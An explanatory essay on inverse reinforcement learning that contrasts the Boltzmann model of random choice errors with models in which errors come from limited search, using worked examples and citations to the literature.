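# Modeling human choice errors as limited search rather than random noise

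## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

People's choices are imperfect evidence of what they want, because people make mistakes. Inferring preferences from behavior therefore requires a model of how those mistakes happen. The usual model in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, treats mistakes as random and less likely when more is at stake. An alternative model attributes them to limited search, meaning the person stopped thinking before reaching the better option. An observer may infer different preferences from the same choice depending on which model they use.

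Both accounts rest on the same few concepts, and an ordinary weekday morning is enough to introduce them.

### States, actions and values

Suppose a person wants to get into a locked office. The key is on the kitchen table, and the office is a bus ride away. Computer scientists describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. Each state includes everything about the person's situation that affects what happens next, which here means where the person is and whether they have the key. The actions are the things the person can do, such as taking the key, walking to the bus stop, riding the bus or unlocking the door. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. In this example, taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

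A reward function represents what the person wants by scoring states or actions. Suppose getting into the office adds 10 points and every action subtracts 1 point for effort. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a policy might include "always take the key before leaving" or "take the key on 19 mornings out of 20".

The action value, written Q, is the total future reward expected after an action if the person acts optimally from then on. For someone at home without the key, taking it has a value of 6, because the person gains 10 points and loses 1 for each of four actions (taking the key, walking, riding and unlocking the door). Walking out without the key has a value of 4, because the best continuation is to turn round at the bus stop, and the walk there and back loses 2 points. Someone who noticed only at the office door would finish with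 2, but Q assumes the best choice at every later step. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest value in every state, so here it starts with taking the key. Many treatments also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which this example leaves out.

### Running a choice model backwards

In reinforcement learning, a machine starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer sees behavior and infers a reward function that could explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behavior was optimal and found that, even then, a large set of reward functions makes any given policy optimal. The set always includes the function that gives zero reward to everything, because every policy is optimal under it.

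One way to live with this ambiguity is to spread belief over many reward functions instead of picking one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), did so by applying Bayes' rule to rewards:

P(R | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R) × P(R)

Here P(R) is the prior, or how plausible the reward function R seemed before the observer saw any behavior. P(behavior | R) is the probability that a person with that reward function would act as this person did. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the posterior, the observer's belief about R after seeing the behavior. Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the person's policy stays the same over time, so the probability of a record of choices is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices.

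To calculate P(behavior | R), the observer needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function R determines the probabilities of their choices. IRL uses this model to infer the reward function from the choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call it a "behavioural model" and point out that a complete account of how rewards lead to choices would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They expect any choice model simple enough to use to be wrong somewhere.

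The simplest choice model assumes that people always choose optimally, and it fails if a person forgets their key even once. Under the reward function given above, an optimal person never leaves home without the key, because 4 is less than 6, so the model gives that action a probability of zero. Suppose the observer has watched 200 mornings, and the person took the key first on 199 of them. The product of the probabilities is still zero, which rules out the true reward function, whatever its prior and whatever the person does next. The only reward functions left are those under which taking the key and leaving it are exactly equally good, such as the one that scores everything zero. The observer has to conclude that the person was indifferent all along, despite getting to the office efficiently on 199 mornings.

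The observer now allows for a wrong action 1 time in 20 and compares two hypotheses. The first is that the person wants to get into the office (prior 90%). The second is that they only want to walk to the bus stop and back (10%), which would make fetching the key a mistake because they don't need it. After one morning without the key, the probability of the first hypothesis drops to about 32%. Later behavior can outweigh that evidence. One morning with the key brings the probability back to 90%, and a second raises it above 99%.

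So the observer needs some model of error, and that model determines how much each action counts and in which direction. A fixed 1 in 20 chance of error is crude. Ramachandran and Amir made the probability of an action rise exponentially with its Q value, which is the Boltzmann model. Their approach still assumes that the person is roughly optimal and that their policy does not change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption of near-optimality as a big limitation when the person is still learning what to do. Its example is someone who tries several genres of film before finding out that they like thrillers best.

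### A slip, or a search that stopped

There are at least two ways to explain the forgotten key. Perhaps the person correctly valued taking the key 2 points above leaving without it, but the phone rang and distracted them. Or perhaps they had planned only as far as catching the bus and hadn't considered the locked door, so leaving at once seemed best because it was quickest. In that case they carried out their plan correctly, and the mistake came from not planning far enough ahead.

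A single action may fit both explanations equally well, but what follows it can help tell them apart. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same example. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, an onlooker might attribute this to a mistaken action, but a mistaken plan seems more likely if they reach the bus stop before turning back.

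*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) contrasts noisily rational actors with boundedly rational planners. The noisy model is an odd description of people facing hard tasks, because someone whose choices vary randomly around the correct values must in some sense have those values, and working them out means solving the whole problem. Under this model, a chess player who loses would have to know the best move and then fail to play it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model people who plan a limited way ahead, carry out that part of the plan, and then plan again.

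The two explanations also make different predictions about repeated choices. If errors are independent slips, the person should choose the higher-value action most often over many repetitions. A search that stops too early tends to stop in the same place again, so the same error recurs in the same situation and does not average out. An observer who takes this systematic error for a random one will not correct the mistake by collecting more data of the same kind. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) warn in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that when a bias repeatedly keeps a person from a preferred option, the observer may conclude that the person never preferred it.

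People make bad choices for reasons other than slips and short searches. Evans and colleagues studied two of these, false beliefs and temptation, and forgetting may be another. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who keeps forgetting their passwords, and an IRL algorithm that infers that this person intends to reset them over and over.

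### The walker and the café

A walker is looking for lunch. A café is in view a short way down the street, and a restaurant is only slightly farther away, around a corner and out of sight. Both are open. The walker knows the neighborhood well enough to remember the restaurant and how to get there with a little more thought, but goes into the café. An observer who has a map and has watched the whole walk wants to infer which place the walker prefers.

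The most obvious explanation for the choice is that the walker prefers the café. The walker may instead prefer the restaurant and have entered the café by mistake, or have settled on the café before considering anything around the corner. The weight Bayes' rule gives each explanation depends on the model of error, and a later section calculates these weights.

The example stipulates that the walker knows the neighborhood in order to rule out ignorance as an explanation. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that this person knew everything would infer that they like walking, when they actually wanted a drink. The observer is wrong about what the person believed. In the case here, the walker has the facts but may not have used them when choosing.

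*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a very similar situation in a maze. An agent goes to a blue star when it is the only one available, and to an orange star when both are available and the orange one is easy to find. When finding the orange star takes a harder search, the agent settles for blue, although the best path to orange is no longer than before. If the two stars carry different rewards, no single reward function makes all three paths optimal, but a limit on how far ahead the agent can look explains them. Showing this takes three paths, whereas the observer in the café case has seen only one walk, which is compatible with all three answers.

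### Who needs the answer, and for what

A phone assistant that could mention the restaurant needs to know whether the walker would welcome the suggestion. In MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Athul Paul Jacob, the lead researcher on the maze work, describes a helper that uses a person's past behavior to foresee a mistake and offer a better way. Infants do something similar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that 18-month-olds offer help to adults whose plans have failed, which requires some grasp of the goal the adult never reached.

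The stakes are larger for AI safety researchers. Steinhardt and Evans took up IRL because others, most notably Stuart Russell, had proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values, and systems much more powerful than any person would then act on those values. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) find that IRL is mathematically very close to dynamic discrete choice, an approach from economics. One of their examples is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so there is little past behavior under a lower tax to learn from. Economists instead estimated what Danish car buyers want, computed what they would do under other tax rates, and found that lowering the tax on cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off.

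Some of these users want to predict or copy behavior, and others want to recover the preferences behind it. For copying, the inferred reward function can be wrong as long as it leads to the right behavior. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm comes close to an expert's performance, as judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Copying behavior would not have been enough for the Danish study, because claims about who is better off are claims about preferences.

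Predicting what people do and inferring what they value can favor different models. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but a few small errors about how the person plans would drop its score below 99%, and an analyst choosing by accuracy would then pick the wrong model. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Assuming that this person likes smoking predicts their behavior well but misrepresents what they value.

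Even a reward function that fits behavior perfectly can be wrong about what the person wants. Rawat and Rust show that an analyst can take the logarithm of the probability of each action, call that the reward, and reproduce the observed behavior exactly. In the commuter's case, this makes taking the key rewarding in itself. If a keypad replaces the office lock, the model still predicts a trip to the kitchen table on as many mornings as before, whereas someone who wanted to get into the office would soon leave the key at home.

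A wrong model of error can fail to capture behavior as well as distort estimates of what people want. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention, generated 100 drives, and searched for the combination of rewards, random error and discounting that made those drives most probable. Even the best combination could not capture the driver's behavior. The researchers had looked for a scenario in which this would happen, and the driver was simulated, so the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are among people.

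In the café case, an observer who only wants to predict where the walker will eat lunch tomorrow may do well by assuming the walker prefers the café. That assumption becomes unreliable if the restaurant puts up a sign on the main street. A walker who prefers the café should ignore the sign, but one who had stopped searching too soon should start turning the corner to the restaurant.

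## The Boltzmann model of random error

In the Boltzmann model, a person in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum covers every action b available in that state. Because the sum is the same for every action, researchers often shorten this to P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)). The rationality parameter β sets how strongly values govern choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing a best action approaches 1. The name comes from physics, where a formula of the same shape gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy.

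In the earlier example, the commuter is at home without the key. Taking the key has a value of 6 and leaving without it has a value of 4. We now add a third option, looking in the fridge, which loses one point and changes nothing else, so its value is 5.

| Action | Value (Q) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 6 | 50.7% | 66.5% | 95.0% |
| Look in the fridge | 5 | 30.7% | 24.5% | 4.7% |
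| Leave without the key | 4 | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0.2% |

No action ever has a probability of zero, so a single morning without the key can no longer rule out the true reward function.

### Whole routes and pairs of options

The options need not be single actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same rule to trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, such as a complete drive across town:

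P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total reward along the trajectory)

Their own formula has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1. When a person compares just two trajectories, A and B, the rule reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

where R(A) and R(B) are their total rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which returns in the section on language models.

The action form and the trajectory form can assign different probabilities to the same route. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two points. One turn at the start leads to route 3, and the other leads to a fork between routes 1 and 2. The trajectory form gives each route a probability of one third. The action form splits the probability evenly at each junction, so route 3 gets one half and routes 1 and 2 get one quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues count this against the action form, since equally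 good routes should be equally likely.

But the trajectory form can make the best action less likely than a worse one. Suppose route 3 is half a point better than the others and β is 1. The turn towards route 3 is then the best first action, but the trajectory form gives it only a 45% chance because the two worse routes have a higher combined probability. The action form gives it 62%. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same distinction in general terms. A Boltzmann policy over action values always makes the best action the most likely one, whereas policies that maximize causal entropy, which extend the trajectory form to actions with uncertain outcomes, may take worse actions with high probability.

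### Two ways to derive it

The first derivation starts from a person who always picks whatever seems best but misjudges how good each option is. Let the apparent value of action a be U(a) = Q(a) + ε(a), where each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx))

Fix the apparent value of a at some number u. The chance that another action b seems no better is exp(−exp(−β(u − Q(b)))), and because the draws are independent, the chance that this holds for all the other actions is the product of such terms. Multiply that product by the probability density of U(a) at u, and write S for Σ_b exp(β Q(b)). The result is

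β exp(β Q(a)) exp(−βu) exp(−S exp(−βu))

Integrating over every possible u leaves exp(β Q(a)) / S, which is the Boltzmann probability.

The standard deviation of the misjudgment is about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 the commuter typically misjudges each option by a little over a point, while the key is worth two points. Economists call such models random-utility models. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists them as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality, but with Gumbel noise the two are the same model. Normally distributed noise would give a slightly different curve.

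The second derivation makes no claim about what goes on in the person's head. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suppose that an observer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many probability distributions fit that one fact. The principle of maximum entropy says to choose the most spread-out of them, which builds in no further assumptions. So the observer maximizes the entropy −Σ p(a) log p(a), subject to the probabilities summing to 1 and the average value Σ p(a) Q(a) equaling the known figure. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero gives

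−log p(a) − 1 + β Q(a) + λ = 0

where β and λ are the multipliers that enforce the two constraints. Solving for p(a) gives p(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a)), and the size of the average shortfall fixes β. In the commuter's case, an average loss of 0.42 points a morning corresponds to β = 1, and a loss of 0.05 points to β = 3.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann rationality is equivalent to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. That holds only if satisficing just means having a certain average shortfall. A commuter who leaves without the key every Monday and Friday, but takes it every other working day, loses 2 points on two days out of five, or an average of 0.8 points per working day. A β of about 0.3 gives the same average loss, even though this person's errors aren't random. If an observer knew the pattern and added it as a constraint, the maximum entropy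 distribution would no longer be the Boltzmann distribution.

Ziebart and colleagues use the same principle with a different constraint. They describe each route by its features, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and require the model's routes to have the same average features as the observed ones. The reward weights are the multipliers on these constraints. Learning raises the weight on a feature whenever the observed routes have more of it on average than the model's routes.

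Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from its start and destination. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, against 77.3% for the action form and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. This is modest evidence for one form of random error over another. They did not test a model of limited search.

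### Luce's axiom and the duplicate problem

Dividing one Boltzmann probability by another cancels the sum:

P(a | s) / P(b | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)))

This ratio depends only on the two options being compared, so the odds between them stay the same whatever else is available. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this property an axiom of choice in 1959. *LESS is More* (2020) explains that, under this axiom, each option has some positive desirability v, and a person chooses it with probability v divided by the sum of v over all the options. The Boltzmann model is the case where v is exp(βQ).

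The axiom gives implausible probabilities when the same option is listed twice. Suppose the walker likes the café and the restaurant equally, so the model gives each a 50% chance. If the café has two doors and the observer lists going in by each door as a separate option, the café's chance rises to two thirds, although nothing about the walker has changed. In the Gumbel derivation, this happens because each door gets its own independent misjudgment, which gives the café two chances to seem best. A real walker who overrates the café would overrate it through both doors.

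Duplicates matter more for trajectories, because any map contains a huge number of nearly identical paths. Earlier extensions of Luce's model group similar options together, and *LESS is More* adapts that idea to trajectories with continuous features. In the three-route example above, if routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a traffic island they pass, 50/25/25 looks like the better prediction after all.

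### What the model commits an observer to

For a given β, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options depends only on the difference in their values. The walker is therefore as likely to miss a better restaurant in plain view as one around the corner, if the two are equally good and equally far away. How long the walker had to think also makes no difference.

When β is positive, a better option is always more likely than a worse one. With two options, the person therefore chooses the worse one less than half the time, or exactly half the time if β is 0. If the commuter could only take the key or leave without it, and left without it on 70% of mornings, no positive or zero β would fit. An observer committed to the model would have to change the reward function instead.

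Errors with larger losses are also rarer in the model. At β = 1, each extra point of loss multiplies the odds of an action by about 0.37. That seems right for slips, since people take more care when more is at stake, but less obviously right for mistakes that cause a large loss and are hard to foresee. If people often make such a mistake, then under the model its frequency is evidence that the loss was not very large.

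Behavior alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward. If every reward in the commuter's problem doubles, so that the values become 12, 10 and 8, and β halves from 1 to 0.5, the choice probabilities stay the same. A person who cares twice as much but chooses half as carefully therefore behaves the same way. Researchers fix either β or the reward scale by convention. Skalse and Abate proved that the wrong β still leaves the ranking of policies intact, so the convention does little harm for a single kind of behavior.

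### Why it became standard

Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential because it met their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". They also tested it on simulated agents that did not fit it, including one that maximized reward over only the next n steps, an early case of limited search. Across random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's original algorithm. But they set n only slightly below the length of the task, so the agent had few chances to make mistakes.

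When actions have deterministic outcomes, fitting the reward weights in Ziebart and colleagues' model is a convex problem, so a standard optimizer won't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The fitted model also matches the demonstrator's average features, so it earns the same average reward as the demonstrator whenever the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

Then Jeon and colleagues showed that the same rule could cover many kinds of human feedback. Their method needs a set of options the person could have chosen and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot behavior. Suppose someone presses a robot's off button when they could have done nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot was about to take. Applying the Boltzmann rule to these two paths turns the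 button press into evidence about reward. Jeon and colleagues treat spoken instructions, physical corrections and even the state in which people leave a room the same way. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, an observer can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses this scheme, for six types of feedback.

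Jeon and colleagues point out that when the set of options is implicit, the observer has to guess it and may get it wrong. If the person's search stopped early, the natural guess is every option that was available, which is wrong because the person chose among only the few they had thought of.

### Letting β vary

One fix is to keep the formula and adjust β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that many researchers leave β at 1 or use one fixed value for every type of feedback, although answering a comparison may be much easier than giving a demonstration. They estimate β separately for each type by telling people what reward to pursue and watching how well they do.

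Guessing β too high turned out to be worse than guessing it too low, which only slows the observer's learning. In the table above, a commuter whose true β is 1 leaves without the key on 9% of mornings. An observer who assumes β = 3 expects this on only 0.2% of mornings, so a single slip counts about 38 times more heavily against the true reward function than it should.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions in a grid world. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. For each reward function, they fitted β on the other four. Fitting β gave better reward estimates from demonstrations than leaving it at 1, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This small study shows only that the method can work outside a simulation.

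In their simulations, fitting β helped when the simulated person undervalued the future, but not when they were overoptimistic about how likely good outcomes were. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a method that knew the true bias. In one case of extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model fitted the behavior almost perfectly but still did worse at recovering the reward, because many reward functions fitted equally well.

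β can also vary from one state to another. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s), so that a person can be careful in familiar situations and erratic in others. In Lerner's trajectory version, β(s) multiplies the reward of each state along the path. A single person's behavior therefore reveals only the product of the two, and a state that matters little looks the same as one the person handles badly. Lerner's way round this is to observe several people who share a goal but differ in skill.

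The evidence for the method is thin so far. In a grid world, it recovered the parameters of agents that Lerner had built to follow the model. The planned tests on human data never took place. β(s) could be low in states where planning is hard, but the observer would have to learn which states those are from the errors, because the formula has no term for difficulty.

### Errors that persist

Changing β does not let the model account for repeated errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person with three routes to work who takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. If the observer knows the reward function, the ordinary Boltzmann model still predicts route B on day five with the same confidence as on day one, because it assumes that past actions have no bearing on the next one given the current state.

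Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

In effect, the person draws one policy at random and keeps it, so errors are still random but are not drawn afresh at every choice. Each action is evidence about which policy the person drew, so after four days on route A the model predicts route A again.

There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes a random vector as an extra input. Each vector produces a different policy, and training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. A second network learns from thousands of simulated players to predict a player's next action from their earlier ones.

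The researchers tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts, and each game lasted about three minutes. The models were given the game's reward function, so they only had to predict each action from the earlier ones. In all three layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained directly on other people's games, without having seen any human play beforehand.

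Part of that gap arose because most of the recorded actions were "stay" (doing nothing), and a model can score well just by predicting "stay" often. With those actions removed, the ordinary model improved, though the policy version still scored higher. Laidlaw and Dragan also used β = 10 for both models, because noisier settings earned almost no reward in the game. They did not fit β to the human players, so a better-tuned Boltzmann model might have come closer.

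The policy version was also more useful for training an AI partner, at least when the other player was a simulation built from human data. Laidlaw and Dragan expect it to improve reward inference too, but leave that to future work. They argue that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain behavior when the reward is known, it cannot recover the correct reward from behavior alone. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong, since a fitted β improved reward estimates even for some simulated people who did not follow the model.

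Laidlaw and Dragan mention limited computation as one reason people repeat themselves, but their formula does not represent it, because a policy's probability depends only on how much reward it earns. After a few lunches, the model would predict that the walker goes to the café. But before the first lunch, it would give that mistake no higher a probability when the restaurant is around the corner than when it is in plain view.

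## Errors that come from limited search or sampling

Budget models assume that a person does a limited amount of work before choosing, then takes whichever option looks best at that point. The person doesn't need to know the true action values, and can miss a good option because it is hard to find.

### Four kinds of budget

A depth limit caps how many steps ahead a person looks. Someone with a search budget of n considers every sequence of n actions, adds up the rewards along it, and adds a guess V̂ at what the final state is worth. The value they assign to action a is the best total they can find that starts with a:

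Q_n(s, a) = max [r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n + V̂(s_n)]

They then take the action with the highest Q_n. The simplest version sets V̂ to zero, so nothing past the horizon counts. That works badly when the only reward comes at the end, because every estimate is zero until the person is nearly there. In Jacob and colleagues' maze task, agents instead estimate a state's value from its distance to each exit and the reward at that exit. If V̂ were always exactly right, looking one step ahead would be enough, so a short horizon causes errors only where V̂ is wrong.

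A limit on states examined caps the number of situations a person thinks through, however far ahead they are. With a limit of 40, a person can look 40 steps down a corridor with no turnings, but only three steps ahead if every step opens three new directions (3 + 9 + 27 = 39). In the version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use, the person tends to examine states that seem to lie on a short route to the goal. After examining n states, the person stops searching and heads for the last one picked, then plans again on arriving there or when something unexpected happens. The limit n is random, drawn from a distribution that makes very short and very long searches unlikely.

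Under a limit on candidates, a person compares only m options. They draw these from the options that could come to mind, value each one correctly, and pick the best, so they can't choose an option they didn't draw, however good it is.

A limit on evaluations restricts how carefully a person judges the options they have already thought of. They draw k noisy evaluations of each option, each equal to the true value plus a random error, and choose the option with the highest average. If one error has standard deviation σ, the average of k has standard deviation σ/√k. For the commuter, taking the key is worth 2 points more than leaving without it. If σ is also 2 and the errors are normally distributed, a commuter who evaluates each action once chooses wrongly 24% of the time. With four evaluations per action the error rate is 8%, and with sixteen it is 0.2%. Of the four budgets, this one is the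 closest to random error, and with one evaluation per option and Gumbel errors it is the Boltzmann model.

### A reward past the horizon

Suppose that going Left pays 3 immediately and going Right pays 10 three steps later, with no other rewards and no discounting. A person who looks one, two or three steps ahead and counts everything later as zero compares 3 with 0 and goes Left every time. If the person looks four steps ahead, the comparison includes the 10, and they go Right every time.

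A Boltzmann chooser with β = 0.5 goes Left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × 7)), or about 3%. Lowering β raises this probability, but only to 50% at β = 0. If the later reward grows from 10 to 100, the Boltzmann chooser almost never goes Left, while the one-step planner still does. Even a rough guess that Right leads to a state worth 5 would be enough to make the planner go Right.

How far ahead a person plans may also vary with the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modeled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model learns one reward function per person and several policies that plan to different depths, then estimates how much weight each depth gets in each state. On episodes not used for training, the model's most likely action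 matched the person's 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes planning over the full horizon. In the overtaking task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

Some of that gain came from combining several policies, which gives a model more ways to fit behavior. But a version with the same policies and a fixed mix of depths within each episode reached only 61.7% and 67.5%, so letting the mix change from moment to moment also helped. Near a vehicle, the weights moved towards shallower policies in the crossing task and towards deeper ones on the highway. These depths are only indirect evidence of how far ahead people look, because the policies also use a learned guess about what lies past the horizon and nobody measured the participants' planning separately. A model trained to copy people's actions, with no reward function, predicted those actions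 better in both tasks.

### A good option that never comes to mind

Suppose that 10% of the options that could come to mind are good. A person who considers five, each drawn independently, misses all the good ones with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. This probability doesn't depend on the stakes, so someone choosing a surgeon this way would miss the good options as often as someone choosing a sandwich.

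That changes if people search more when the stakes are higher. Suppose considering each candidate takes effort worth 0.05 points, and the person decides in advance how many to consider. After m candidates, the chance that none was good is 0.9^m, so considering one more adds an average of 0.1 × 0.9^m × the gain from a good option. The person adds candidates as long as this exceeds 0.05. The table gives the chance of ending up with an ordinary option for a person following this rule, a person with a fixed limit of five candidates, and a Boltzmann chooser facing a long menu with the same mix of options.

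| Gain from a good option | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Five candidates | Search that responds to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 59% | 48% (7 candidates) |
| 5 | 6% | 59% | 10% (22 candidates) |
| 10 | 0.04% | 59% | 5% (29 candidates) |

So errors that become rarer as the stakes rise don't rule out limited search. The rate of decline is more informative, because with costly search the error rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the gain, while in the Boltzmann model it soon falls exponentially. Diasakos (2009), in *Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems*, similarly concludes that when looking further ahead is costly, a person's choices come closer to those of a rational agent as the problem gets simpler, or as the benefits of deeper search grow relative to its costs.

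Higher stakes can make people search more only if they know about the stakes before searching. Someone choosing a surgeon is aware of them, but the commuter who hasn't thought about the locked door doesn't know there is anything to think about.

### From Simon to resource rationality

The idea that thinking uses limited resources goes back to Herbert Simon. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) recount Simon's argument, made in papers from 1955 and 1956, that good decision strategies have to suit both the environment and the mind's limits. Satisficing, which means stopping the search at the first option that is good enough, can then be more sensible than looking for the best one.

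Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the decision to stop thinking into a calculation in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Thinking can only help by changing what a person does. The value of a computation is therefore the expected value of the action they would choose after it, minus that of the action they would choose now, minus whatever is lost by taking the time to do it. The stopping rule in the surgeon example is a simple case of this calculation. The rule is hard to apply to every thought because working out what a computation is worth also takes computation.

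One response is to judge the whole program instead of each step. A program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program the same machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths credit this idea to AI researchers including Eric Horvitz and Russell, and note that the standard is attainable by definition. Resource rationality applies the idea to people, hypothesizing that they use their limited computation about as well as possible.

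A budget model doesn't have to accept that hypothesis, since a person may stop too early by any standard or take an hour to choose a sandwich. Lieder and Griffiths point out that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behavior, and an observer who may pick any budget, any guess about the future and any order of search can explain almost any choice after the fact. Resource rationality rules out many of these explanations by requiring the budget to be sensible. If people use their effort badly, it will also rule out some correct explanations.

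### What errors from limited search look like

The most direct sign of limited search is an error rate that rises when an option becomes harder to find while its value stays the same. The Boltzmann model predicts no such rise. A researcher could test for this with the walker by comparing two restaurants that are equally good and equally far away, one at the end of a straight street and one reached by making three turns. The two walks must also be equally pleasant, or a difference in error rates might reflect a difference in value.

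Whether errors recur in the same place depends on which part of the search is limited. A planner that looks only one step ahead goes Left on every visit. When the number of candidates is limited, errors recur if the same options come to mind each time. A walker who thinks of five places has a 59% chance of missing all the good ones on a given day. If the walker thinks of five new places every day, the chance of missing the good ones five days running is only 7%. If the same five come to mind every day, a walker who misses the good ones on the first day misses them on all five, so the chance stays at 59%. Errors from noisy evaluations average out over many choices, as slips do, if the noise is drawn fresh each time.

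The errors should also shrink when the person has more time, more expertise or a hint. Jacob and colleagues fitted search budgets to human chess games and found larger budgets for stronger players and for games with more time per move. More time is weak evidence on its own, because people who aren't in a hurry also make fewer slips, which a larger β would describe. Hints are stronger evidence. In their maze example, an agent that settles for the nearer star might need only the advice to move right at the start. This advice saves the agent some search without changing any reward or distance. Someone who had already found the better star and chosen against it would ignore the advice.

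### Other causes of the same mistake

Several other limits can send a person Left, and each calls for a different test.

Steep discounting can also lead a person to choose Left. Someone who multiplies rewards by a factor γ for every step of delay values Right at 10γ³, and so goes Left if γ is below about 0.67. Raising the later reward distinguishes this person from a one-step planner. At γ = 0.6, the discounter chooses Right once it pays more than about 14, but the one-step planner still goes Left. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount rate can reproduce a strict cutoff, because exponential discounting gives every future reward some weight and a cutoff gives none to rewards past the horizon. The proof concerns weights, so a discounter and a planner can still agree on any particular choice.

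People who discount hyperbolically also change their minds. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Someone who foresees this kind of reversal may take a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid walking past a donut shop. A short search wouldn't give them a reason to make that detour. But a discounter who doesn't foresee the temptation takes the short route and ends up with a donut, so the lack of a detour doesn't rule out hyperbolic discounting.

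Discounting is harder to tell apart from a limit on evaluations. In Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, a perfectly patient person imagines a future reward, and the variance of the error in what they imagine grows in proportion to the delay t. Because the person knows that the image is unreliable, they pull it towards what they would have expected anyway, which is zero in the simplest case. On average, a reward u then looks like

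u / (1 + αt)

where α is the variance of the error at a delay of one step, divided by the variance of rewards in general. This is the standard formula for hyperbolic discounting. With α = 1, the 10 that is three steps away looks like 2.5 on average, so the person usually takes the 3. If they average four independent imagined outcomes, α drops to 0.25, the 10 looks like about 5.7, and they usually go Right. Random errors of evaluation can therefore cause a systematic mistake, as long as the person corrects for them in this way.

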